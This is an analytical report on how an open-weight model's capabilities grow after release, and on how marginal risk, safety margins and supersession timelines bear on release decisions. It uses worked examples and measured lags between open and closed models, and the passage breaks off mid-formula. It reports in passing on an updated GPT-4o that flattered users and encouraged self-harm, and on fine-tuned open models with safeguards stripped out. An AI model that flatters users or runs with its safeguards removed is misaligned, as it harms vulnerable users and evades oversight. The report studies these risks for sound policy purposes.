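# Whether an open-weight model's later improvement matters once newer open models surpass it

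## Why would a model's later growth bear on the decision to release it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send requests to its servers and get replies. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude 4 as closed. They avoid the popular term "open source" for most downloadable models because developers usually withhold the training code and data.

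Open weights let researchers inspect a model, small firms build on it, and hospitals run it without sending records to a third party. They also let anyone train away the model's refusals. People keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so the tests a developer relies on when deciding to release it won't show everything it can later do. How far ahead the developer should look is unsettled.

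### Why nobody can take a release back

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by the time Casper and colleagues wrote. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering the weights, but it could not have changed or withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

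Bengio and colleagues regard removing a model from the big hosting sites as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though not to a motivated person who can find a copy elsewhere. Restricting who may download a model is also weak protection. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, and the weights became effectively public anyway. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what the developer of a closed model can still do: update safety filters, watch for suspicious use, revoke a customer's access or shut the model down. The developer can also release the weights later, a step it cannot reverse.

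### How released weights gain capability

Post-release growth is the increase in what people can do with a fixed set of released weights through later fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of examples), tools and better methods of use. In one benign case, cited in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models to make gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of classifiers that check text against a written safety policy. The same procedure can also make a model better at a harmful task.

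Tools extend what a model can do in a different way. A model with a web browser can look up facts it never learned. Programmers also build scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools, returns the results and prompts it to try again. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that rewriting the scaffold can expand what a coding system achieves without changing its model.

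Better prompting can improve an open-weight model without any programming. *NIBench* (2026) tested 19 language models on 56 brain-imaging tasks, with and without the analysis protocol in the instructions. Including the protocol raised the eight open-weight models' scores by an average of 0.38 on a scale that runs to 1, compared with only 0.09 for the closed models. Part of that gain came from the expertise of whoever wrote the protocol, but written instructions spread as easily as weights do.

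*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains. It expressed each gain as the extra computing power a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. For most of the techniques surveyed, this was more than five times the original amount, and for some more than twenty. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training. These are estimates from published results on the systems of 2023, and different techniques help with different tasks, so multiplying the figures together would be misleading. The low cost may matter more than the size of the gains, because it lets many groups improve a leading model they could never afford to train.

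### The safety margin and its horizon

A developer worried about growth can keep a safety margin between the model's measured capability and a danger threshold, to allow for later improvement and measurement error. The horizon is the length of time after release that the margin is meant to cover, and changing it can change the release decision even when the model and its test results stay the same. Suppose the danger threshold is 100, the model measures 85, the developer allows 5 points for error, and outsiders add 5 points a year. The developer would release the model on a one-year horizon, because it could reach 95, but not on a three-year horizon, because it could reach 105.

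The developer of a closed model need not look far ahead before release, because it can test again when better tools appear and restrict or withdraw the model if the margin has gone. Developers do not always use that freedom well. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* notes that company policies mostly tie re-testing to training events, such as a finished training run, so an improved scaffold may not trigger a new test. The developer of an open model can also re-test, and may learn something useful for its next model, but the results come too late to change the release.

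In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) want developers who test an open model to judge it by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning. They also want developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability at release than a closed one. The framework is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that releases open models.

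OpenAI attempted a test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers fine-tuned the model for biological and hacking tasks to see whether it could reach the level that OpenAI's policy labels "High". Bengio and colleagues report the company's finding that it did not. METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the method but did not assess the merits of releasing the weights. Such a test is much better than guessing what hostile fine-tuning could achieve, but it measures only what skilled people could do with the methods of 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term "capability overhang" for improvement after release that goes well beyond what the first safety evaluations showed. The margin has to cover this later improvement, and how large the improvement is depends on how many years of other people's work one counts.

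### Marginal risk

The reasoning so far concerns one model and one threshold, but people already have other models, search engines and textbooks. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with this baseline of existing tools. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a high-level consensus had formed by January 2025 that openness should be judged by marginal risk.

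The standard method comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper applies the method's six steps to two kinds of misuse: automated searching for flaws in software, and sexual images of real people altered without their consent.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. For software flaws these are lone hackers, small groups and states. For images they are mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures.
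2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws. Image abusers had Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Establish the existing defences. Security teams layer their protections and pay outsiders to report flaws. Online platforms can take down abusive images, though the software for making them had already spread widely.
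4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. For images they found documented harm: people had fine-tuned open models to depict particular victims, and non-experts could then use the results.
5. Ask how easily society can defend against the added risk. Defenders can use language models to find flaws too. Image models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible, although a crackdown on versions tailored for abuse is.
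6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how attackers will adapt.

They concluded that open models then added little risk in the software case and considerable risk in the image case. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. In a companion post, Kapoor and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without a baseline. Researchers at MIT warned in 2023 that open language models could help people create dangerous pathogens, but they did not compare the models with the internet. When RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with the internet alone.

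The six steps do not fix a time span. "Existing" risk suggests a comparison on the day of release, but Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical baselines, and their sixth step leaves room for forecasts. An analyst could follow the method and compare a model with its rivals on release day, a year later, or for as long as copies survive. The date matters for the software verdict, which assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and had written working exploits for them. Because that model is closed, the news does not by itself overturn a verdict about open models, but it puts the assumption in doubt two years later, while the open models of early 2024 are still in circulation.

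Kapoor and colleagues did warn in the companion post that low marginal risk today is no proof about the future. Tse and colleagues put it more directly: a comparison at the point of release does not settle how much harm a release could cause downstream. Neither group names a date at which the comparing should stop. (Bengio and colleagues add a separate worry, that small increases from successive releases can build up.)

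### Two positions on the horizon

Few people have argued about the horizon in so many words, and the case on each side draws mostly on work about neighbouring questions.

One position holds that a model's later growth stops mattering once a better open model exists. A person planning harm can choose among all available models. If a newer one does the job better on the same hardware and for the same money, the older model's gains don't make that person more dangerous, however large those gains are. Many improvements also carry over, since people can often reuse a good prompt or scaffold with the newer model. The margin therefore needs to last only until supersession, the point at which another open model outperforms the old one, including its improved versions, for a stated task, user and budget. That may come soon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)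 puts advanced open models only several months behind the closed frontier. This is not the interval between one open model and the next, but it does suggest a steady supply of stronger open models. Among developers, Thinking Machines has come nearest to this reasoning. It released its Inkling models in 2026 after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. But it compared them only with models already available, not with future ones, and it called a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient".

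The opposing view is that people continue to use old models for harm after better ones appear. A newer model may top every public ranking and still be the worse choice for a particular abuser, because it needs a bigger computer, because nobody has yet stripped its safeguards, or because its developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The old model runs on hardware the abuser already owns, and others have already written guides to using it. Abusers also need little skill, since, as Tse and colleagues point out, one professional team can remove the safeguards and share the result for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that thousands of open text models exist in versions fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues expect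 the misuse of already-released image models to continue even if future ones have robust protections. If that is right, the arrival of the next strong model is too early for a margin to expire. However, none of these researchers proposes a number of years, and evidence that people misuse open models does not show that they prefer old ones.

### Improvement, use and added risk

The two sides can misunderstand each other because "does the old model still matter?" combines three questions that need different evidence. Testing the model's latest derivatives, the versions others have made by altering its weights, shows whether it is still improving. Downloads and server records help show whether anyone still uses it. Judging whether it still adds to risk requires comparing what its users do with it to what they would do if they had to rely on something else.

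Whether a model keeps improving, whether people keep using it, and whether it adds to risk are separate questions. Hobbyists may keep raising an old model's scores after every serious user has moved to a successor. Millions of people may keep running a model out of habit when a more capable one is just as cheap and easy to get, in which case the older model's popularity adds little danger. The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b show that people wanted the model, but not what they would have downloaded in its place. Conversely, an image model that nobody has improved for years may still add to risk if it is the only one that runs on an abuser's laptop and makes the images the abuser wants. A language model with hardly any users left could also add a great deal of risk if one of them has a derivative that does something dangerous which no newer open model can yet do.

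## How can one release's contribution to risk be calculated over time?

An analyst can repeat the marginal-risk comparison for each month after a release. Let A(t) be the best capability anyone can get from the released model t months after release, including every fine-tune, tool and prompting method people have found by then. Let B(t) be the best anyone can get from all other open models at that time. Then:

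contribution at time t = max(0, A(t) − B(t))

The "max" keeps the contribution at zero instead of negative when other models are better, since a worse model does not stop anyone from using a better one.

OpenAI has in effect calculated one point on this curve, A minus B on a single date. Before releasing gpt-oss, its researchers gave extra weight to marginal risk, which they called differential harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with closed models and with three open ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Evidence about the rest of the curve is scarce, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much counterfactual risk open models pose compared with closed ones. The example below therefore uses invented numbers.

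### A worked example

Other open models start at 100 on some capability scale, and every four months a new one comes out that scores 8 points higher. The released model starts at 104 and gains 1 point a month through post-release growth until it reaches 110.

| Month | Released model, A | Other open models, B | Contribution | Contribution without growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
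| 1 | 105 | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 106 | 100 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 107 | 100 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 108 | 108 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 109 | 108 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 110 | 108 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 110 | 108 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 110 | 116 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 27 | 16 |

The totals are in point-months, where one point-month is a lead of one point lasting one month. Growth raises the total from 16 to 27 and doubles the time until the model is superseded. The original 104-point model falls behind a newcomer in month 4. Its improved versions draw level with the newcomer that month and lead again from month 5 until month 8, even though other open models improve twice as fast on average.

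The total depends on when rival models are released as well as how fast they improve on average. If the other models gained 2 points every month instead of 8 points every fourth month, the contributions would be 4, 3, 2 and 1, then zero, for a total of only 10. Long gaps between releases raise the total because the old model keeps improving while its rivals stay the same.

The 69% increase in the table is in point-months, which don't measure harm, so it doesn't mean 69% more damage. One extra point may make no difference to an attacker, or it may be enough to make an attack work.

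### Bringing a danger forward

Suppose the danger begins at 106. The growing model reaches 106 in month 2 and the other open models pass it in month 4, so the release brings the danger forward by two months. Without growth, the model would stay at 104. Growth can therefore determine whether a release adds risk, even when other models soon surpass it. A developer who tested the model on release day and projected its growth only one month ahead would have seen no problem.

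The threshold also affects how far ahead the developer needs to look, because a release adds to a particular danger only until other open models would have reached it anyway. For the danger at 106, that happens in month 4, so later growth doesn't matter. If a second danger begins at 110, the released model reaches it in month 6, again two months before the others, so the developer needs to look ahead to month 8.

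A release can arguably be blamed for a danger that was coming anyway if it made the danger come sooner. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, discusses a similar case in which X does something that will kill a man within minutes, but Y shoots him dead first. The man would have died without Y, yet it seems plain that Y killed him. Petersson draws on the philosopher David Lewis to revise the usual test of causation, so that an act counts as a cause if, without it, the event would not have happened, or would not have happened in the same way or at the same time. By that test, the danger's early arrival is an effect of the release. But the test also counts a breeze that slightly deflects the bullet as a cause of death, so it still matters how much earlier the danger comes and how important that extra time is.

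The value of delaying a capability's spread depends largely on how defenders use the time. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its spread to everyone. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner distinguishes the frontier, which keeps moving, from a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. A fixed level gets cheaper to reach every year, so Toner thinks that trying to contain it indefinitely is futile but that delaying it a little is worthwhile. The buffer grows if developers hold back wide access for longer or if researchers forecast the capability sooner.

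In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) had earlier described the same interval as a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. They point out that publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities at once. However, some of those capabilities may not exist until the model is improved after release. In the example, if a closed model had reached 106 four months before the release, defenders would have had eight months to prepare without the release and six with it.

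Real buffers may be about that short. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open models 4 to 7 months behind comparable closed ones. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Two months is between two-sevenths and half of that time.

The release's effect on defenders depends on when they finish their defence. In the example, if they complete a defence against the 106-point danger in month 1, the release adds no exposure. If they finish in month 4, it creates two months of exposure where there would have been none. If they finish in month 10, exposure rises from six months to eight. If they never finish, the extra two months are a small part of a long period of exposure.

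In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its closed model Mythos to a small group of organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that the hard part of using this buffer is finishing the repairs. AI finds flaws faster than people can test and install the repairs, and many hospitals and water utilities lack the staff to use such a model at all. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools those defenders can run, and send engineers to install them. They also note that a buffer delays useful products, keeps outsiders from checking the developer's claims, and leaves organisations without access behind. The wider aim is to reduce the harm expected from a given spread of a capability, which Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues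 (2024) call adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*.

### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that only the released model improves between releases. That usually underestimates the other open models, because many improvements carry over from one model to another. Suppose every open model, including the one at 100 in month 0, also gains 1 point a month for its first six months. The contributions are then 4 in each of the first four months and zero afterwards, for a total of 16, the same as if no model had improved. Shared methods shorten the horizon from eight months to four. But the released model still reaches 106 in month 2, while the others, at 103 in month 3, don't cross the danger threshold until the new release in month 4. Shared improvement therefore reduces the released model's lead, but the danger still comes two months early.

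OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival models after its researchers had fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rivals. That would tend to exaggerate how much risk gpt-oss added, which is the right direction to err in for a safety test.

Toner warns that somebody may invent a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. If it added 10 points to every open model overnight, A and B would rise together and no model's contribution would change, even though several models might cross a danger threshold that day.

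Other corrections also shorten the horizon. B(t) leaves out search engines, specialised software and closed models whose safeguards people can get around, and including them can only raise the baseline. Specialised systems can take surprisingly little computing power to build. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Some tasks also have a ceiling, beyond which more capability makes no practical difference. If nothing above 106 helps the attacker, the contributions in the example are 4, 5, 6 and 6, then fall to zero in month 4, when the 108-point model arrives.

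Cost can instead increase a release's contribution, because a newer model does not replace it for someone who cannot afford to run the newer one. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, who each become able to train a model with some dangerous "Capability X" at a different date as training gets cheaper. Open weights spare the later two the cost of training but not the cost of running the model. B(t) therefore has to be the best alternative within a particular user's budget. If each new open model takes four extra months to appear in a version that a given user can afford, the best alternative for that user stays at 100 until month 8 and at 108 until month 12. The total contribution then rises from 27 to 67 point-months, the horizon grows from eight months to twelve, and the danger at 106 comes six months early instead of two.

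Prices for open models differ widely. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 to run with GLM-5.2, the best of the open models it had tested at hacking, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. A difference of $45 would hardly stop someone planning a single attack, but it might matter to someone planning thousands. It is also a poor guide to the price of the hardware needed to run either model privately.

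A successor may also be better in general without having the harmful skill. If later models all lack it, for instance because their developers filtered the training data, B(t) for that task stays at 100. The old model's lead reaches 10 points in month 6 and stays there until another open model acquires the skill, so being surpassed on general benchmarks doesn't show when that lead can end. Even within hacking, results on one kind of task may not hold for another. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short, separate tasks, but on long attacks through a simulated company network it matched only a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, but a developer should still compare models on the task it is worried about.

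The subtraction also assumes that the other models would have come out anyway. This assumption can be wrong if a competitor builds its model from the released weights or releases its own model sooner in response. Suppose that without the release, the 108-point model would have come out in month 8 instead of month 4, and all later models would also have been four months later. The right comparison is between the best open model available with the release and the best that would have been available without it. In months 4 to 7 the difference is 8, 9, 10 and 10 points, compared with 0, 1, 2 and 2 in the original table. From month 8 the released model is obsolete, but its effect continues through its successors, and the difference is 8 points every month for as long as the field stays ahead of where it would have been.

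Safeguards can also depend on other releases. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published company safety frameworks refer in some way to competitors' models. OpenAI's, for example, allows the company to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would have to remain more protective than the other developer. It is hard to establish whether any particular open release has had this effect, so this assumption probably makes the horizon more uncertain than it makes it longer.

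Finally, a release's contribution to risk can return to zero while the harm remains, as with a stolen database or a released pathogen. Permanent harm does not change when a better model arrives, but it makes the months before then more important, and a long period without new harm afterwards does not offset it. The calculation may also need to cover a longer period if people use the model's lead to make something that lasts. For example, a working attack program that someone wrote with the model in month 3 may still run in month 20 without any model.

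### Two equal models

Suppose two developers each release a model at 104 on the same day, while every other open model is at 100, and neither new model improves afterward. Each developer subtracts the other model's score from its own and correctly finds that its release adds 104 − 104 = 0 points. But without either release, the best open model would be at 100, so together the two releases add 4 points. The separate results don't sum to 4 because each developer takes the other's release as given.

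Philosophers call this overdetermination. In Derek Parfit's standard case, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, so neither shot alone made a difference to whether he died. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. As Petersson describes the view, the relevant set is the smallest set of acts for which the victim would have escaped harm if nobody had performed any of them. For the two models, that set contains both releases.

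Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), an unpublished draft, he argued that two people may each act rightly given what the other does, even though they act wrongly together. This suggests that zero can be the right answer for one of the two developers but the wrong one for a regulator. A developer who is certain that its rival will release prevents nothing by holding back, whereas a rule that binds both prevents the whole 4 points.

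Developers are seldom certain whether a rival will release an equal model. If a developer puts the chance at 50%, its expected contribution is 2 points, the average of 4 if the rival does not release and 0 if it does. Chockler and Halpern offer a different measure in *Responsibility and Blame*. They count the smallest number of other things, N, that would have to change before the outcome depended on a given act, and set the degree of responsibility at 1/(N + 1). In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. With two equal releases, only the other release would have to be removed, so each developer's degree is 1/2. These degrees are not shares of the harm, because the eleven voters' degrees add up to almost 2, but they avoid the conclusion that nobody was responsible. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree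 of blame, which averages responsibility over what a person had reason to expect. For the developer with the uncertain rival, it is 3/4, the average of 1 if it releases alone and 1/2 if both release.

As more developers join, the gap widens between the risk each one adds and the risk they create together. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a critique of the concept, gave a deliberately bleak example about advanced AI in general. Each developer has an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90% chance of doing so. The overall risk is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. The third developer can therefore claim to add less than 3 percentage points, even though the three together create a risk of almost 90%.

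Courts have faced this problem in cases of physical harm. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could show that the worker would have fallen ill even without its mine, but some jurisdictions would still hold each of them liable.

Whether a release's individual contribution is zero also depends on how people use the models. According to Williams and colleagues, weakening one model's safeguards when an equally capable, poorly protected model already exists adds no misuse risk only if three conditions hold: malicious users know about the existing model, can switch to it easily, and gain no advantage from using both. They find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The same conditions apply to a second open release. If two models both score 104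 but have different strengths, and a user can reach 107 by combining them, the second release still adds 3 points.

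## How soon do newer open models overtake an older one?

The worked example assumed that a stronger open model arrives every four months. The actual interval should be measured from the release of one open model to the release of another that beats it. People looking for a real figure often quote the frontier lag instead, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and the first open-weight model reaching it.

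How far open models trail closed ones doesn't determine how quickly newer open models overtake older ones. If open models were two years behind closed ones but a better one came out every month, each would lose its lead within a month. But each would lead for a year if only one came out annually, even if it was just a few weeks behind the best closed model.

The lag between the best closed and open models estimates how soon newer open models will overtake an older one if the older model matched the best closed models when its weights were released. Other open developers would then need roughly that long to catch up, assuming the release itself doesn't help them. Most open models start well behind the closed frontier, so they lose their lead sooner.

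### Counting the record-setters

The dates of record-setting open models show how soon each was overtaken. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), uses scores for 324 open models from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to identify those that beat every earlier open model. It lists 23 as of 17 June 2026.

There are 22 intervals between the 23 records. The scores go back to 2023, so a reasonable starting point is July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 70B. The latest model to set a record is GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

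35 months / 22 intervals ≈ 1.6 months per record

That is about seven weeks. Starting in January 2023 would give 1.9 months and starting in December 2023 would give 1.4, so the exact start date doesn't matter much. The early records are the least reliable, because Artificial Analysis scores old models on today's hard tests. The 2023 models all do badly on these tests, so their order is partly luck.

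The other 301 models never led on this general score, because a higher-scoring open model already existed when each came out. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was in a similar position on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research group Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. It scores 140.8, while a version of Qwen3 that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier scores 145.8. That version has about twice as many parameters, though, so gpt-oss-120b was easier to run.

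Epoch AI's scores also show how uneven the intervals are. Each open model in this table scores higher than the one above it.

| Model | Release date | ECI score | Days until a higher score (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 129 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 70 |
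| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | |

Newer open models overtook older ones after an average of 65 days and a median of 58. These are upper limits, because an open model that Epoch AI had not scored could have overtaken the older one sooner. Epoch AI does not specify how people can get GLM-5.1. Without that model, Kimi K2.5 lasts 83 days before a newer open model overtakes it. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when Z.ai released it, 57 days after Kimi K2.6.

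Turnover at the top of the whole field, including closed models, is about as fast. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch AI counted 17 lead changes since February 2024, with models holding the lead for a median of about seven weeks. But OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for about a year, and its o1 later led for just over three months. A developer about to release a model far ahead of its open rivals should plan for a lead closer to those than to the median.

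A higher score also does not always mean a better model. DeepSeek V3.2 scores 0.7 points higher than Qwen3, but the uncertainty range around each score runs from about 3 points below it to 6 or 7 above. If a newer model must lead by 4 points to count as overtaking an older one, overtaking takes longer. R1-0528 then lasts up to 187 days, Qwen3 up to 256 and DeepSeek V3.2 up to 140, or roughly five to eight months. The same figures apply if outsiders add 4 points to the old model after its release, nobody improves the newer models, and a newer model has to match the improved version.

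For a developer worried about hacking, the relevant interval is how long a model leads on hacking tests, where there is less evidence. DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026, and it performed about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model. GLM-5.2, released 53 days later, matched the newer Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that by mid-October GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open model on a hacking version of the ECI. The lead therefore changed twice in under six months, or once every three months or less. Newer models may not have surpassed V4-Pro on cost, though.

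### How far open models trail closed ones

The frontier lag still matters as preparation time for defenders. Estimates run from about three months to ten.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the leading model by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. Its May 2026 update gives a lag of four months, or 8 points, but covers only the first five months of 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. To test this, it re-estimated all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the re-estimates.

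This test favors open models. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, closing the 8-point gap would take a similar time, 8/14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

A comparison across 17 benchmarks found longer lags. It measured the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model doing the same, with thresholds usually spaced 5 percentage points apart. In 2026, the lag was about 4 to 6 months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on the eight with private questions.

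Estimates for hacking mostly fall between these. Epoch AI's figure in October 2026 was 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes Epoch AI's hacking index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and measured how long the ones a model could complete would take a human. It found open models about 5.7 months behind, The Decoder reports. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

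### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different models in different years. But even for GLM-5.2 alone, the lag depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, in yaroslavvb's tracker | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
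| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The measured gap between models depends heavily on whether developers can see the benchmark's questions. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train the model on similar ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on an unpublished benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 42% there and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public coding benchmark, the same two models were only 6 percentage points apart. The private test may also be harder, which would spread the scores out, so practice may not explain all of that difference.

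Private tests can instead underrate open models. Testers often keep their questions secret by running these models through outside hosting companies that promise not to retain data, but a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

All these figures cover only past lags. A lag is counted only once an open model catches up, so a recent leap by a closed model cannot lengthen the estimate until then. AISI cautions that the narrower gap it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI adds that leading closed developers do not always release their best models, which makes the true lag longer than the measured one.

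Researchers disagree on whether open models' lag behind closed ones is growing or shrinking. In yaroslavvb's tracker, it fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. In the 17-benchmark comparison, it was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divided the history of language models into three eras, chose new benchmarks for each, and measured how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. That time roughly halved with each era. R1-0528 took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, and Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5.

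Three eras are too few to show a clear trend, and the last figure depends on the choice of starting model. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues also note that Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. The private tests seem the better guide to what a model can do on an unfamiliar task, so a lag of six months or more is more believable than a lag of three months.

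### When a small model overtakes a large one

The best open models mostly need a server, and models that run on a home computer take longer to reach the same level. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models of any kind with models small enough to run on one top gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500. The small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, according to the Longterm Wiki's copy of Epoch AI's page. Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

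This lag is also measured against the whole frontier. That autumn, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models of any size were about 3 months behind. Subtracting those 3 months suggests that a small open model equals a large one roughly 3 to 9 months later. The two estimates use different benchmarks, so this range is only a guide.

Epoch AI lists no newer version of the hardware comparison in its work on open models through October 2026, but its ECI data allow a partial check. In February 2026 Alibaba offered Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model whose 35 billion parameters would fit on the graphics card in Epoch AI's comparison. It scores 144.9 on the ECI, above the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1-0528 from nine months earlier and just below the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 from seven months earlier. If the downloadable version performs as well as the hosted one, both results fit the upper part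 of the 3-to-9-month range.

Research on capability per parameter helps to explain these waits. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

where the effective parameters are the number that a reference model would need to perform equally well. A 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 4-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Xiao and colleagues trained a series of small reference models to estimate how performance rises with size, then measured 29 open models on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density available followed

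ln(density) = 0.007t + B

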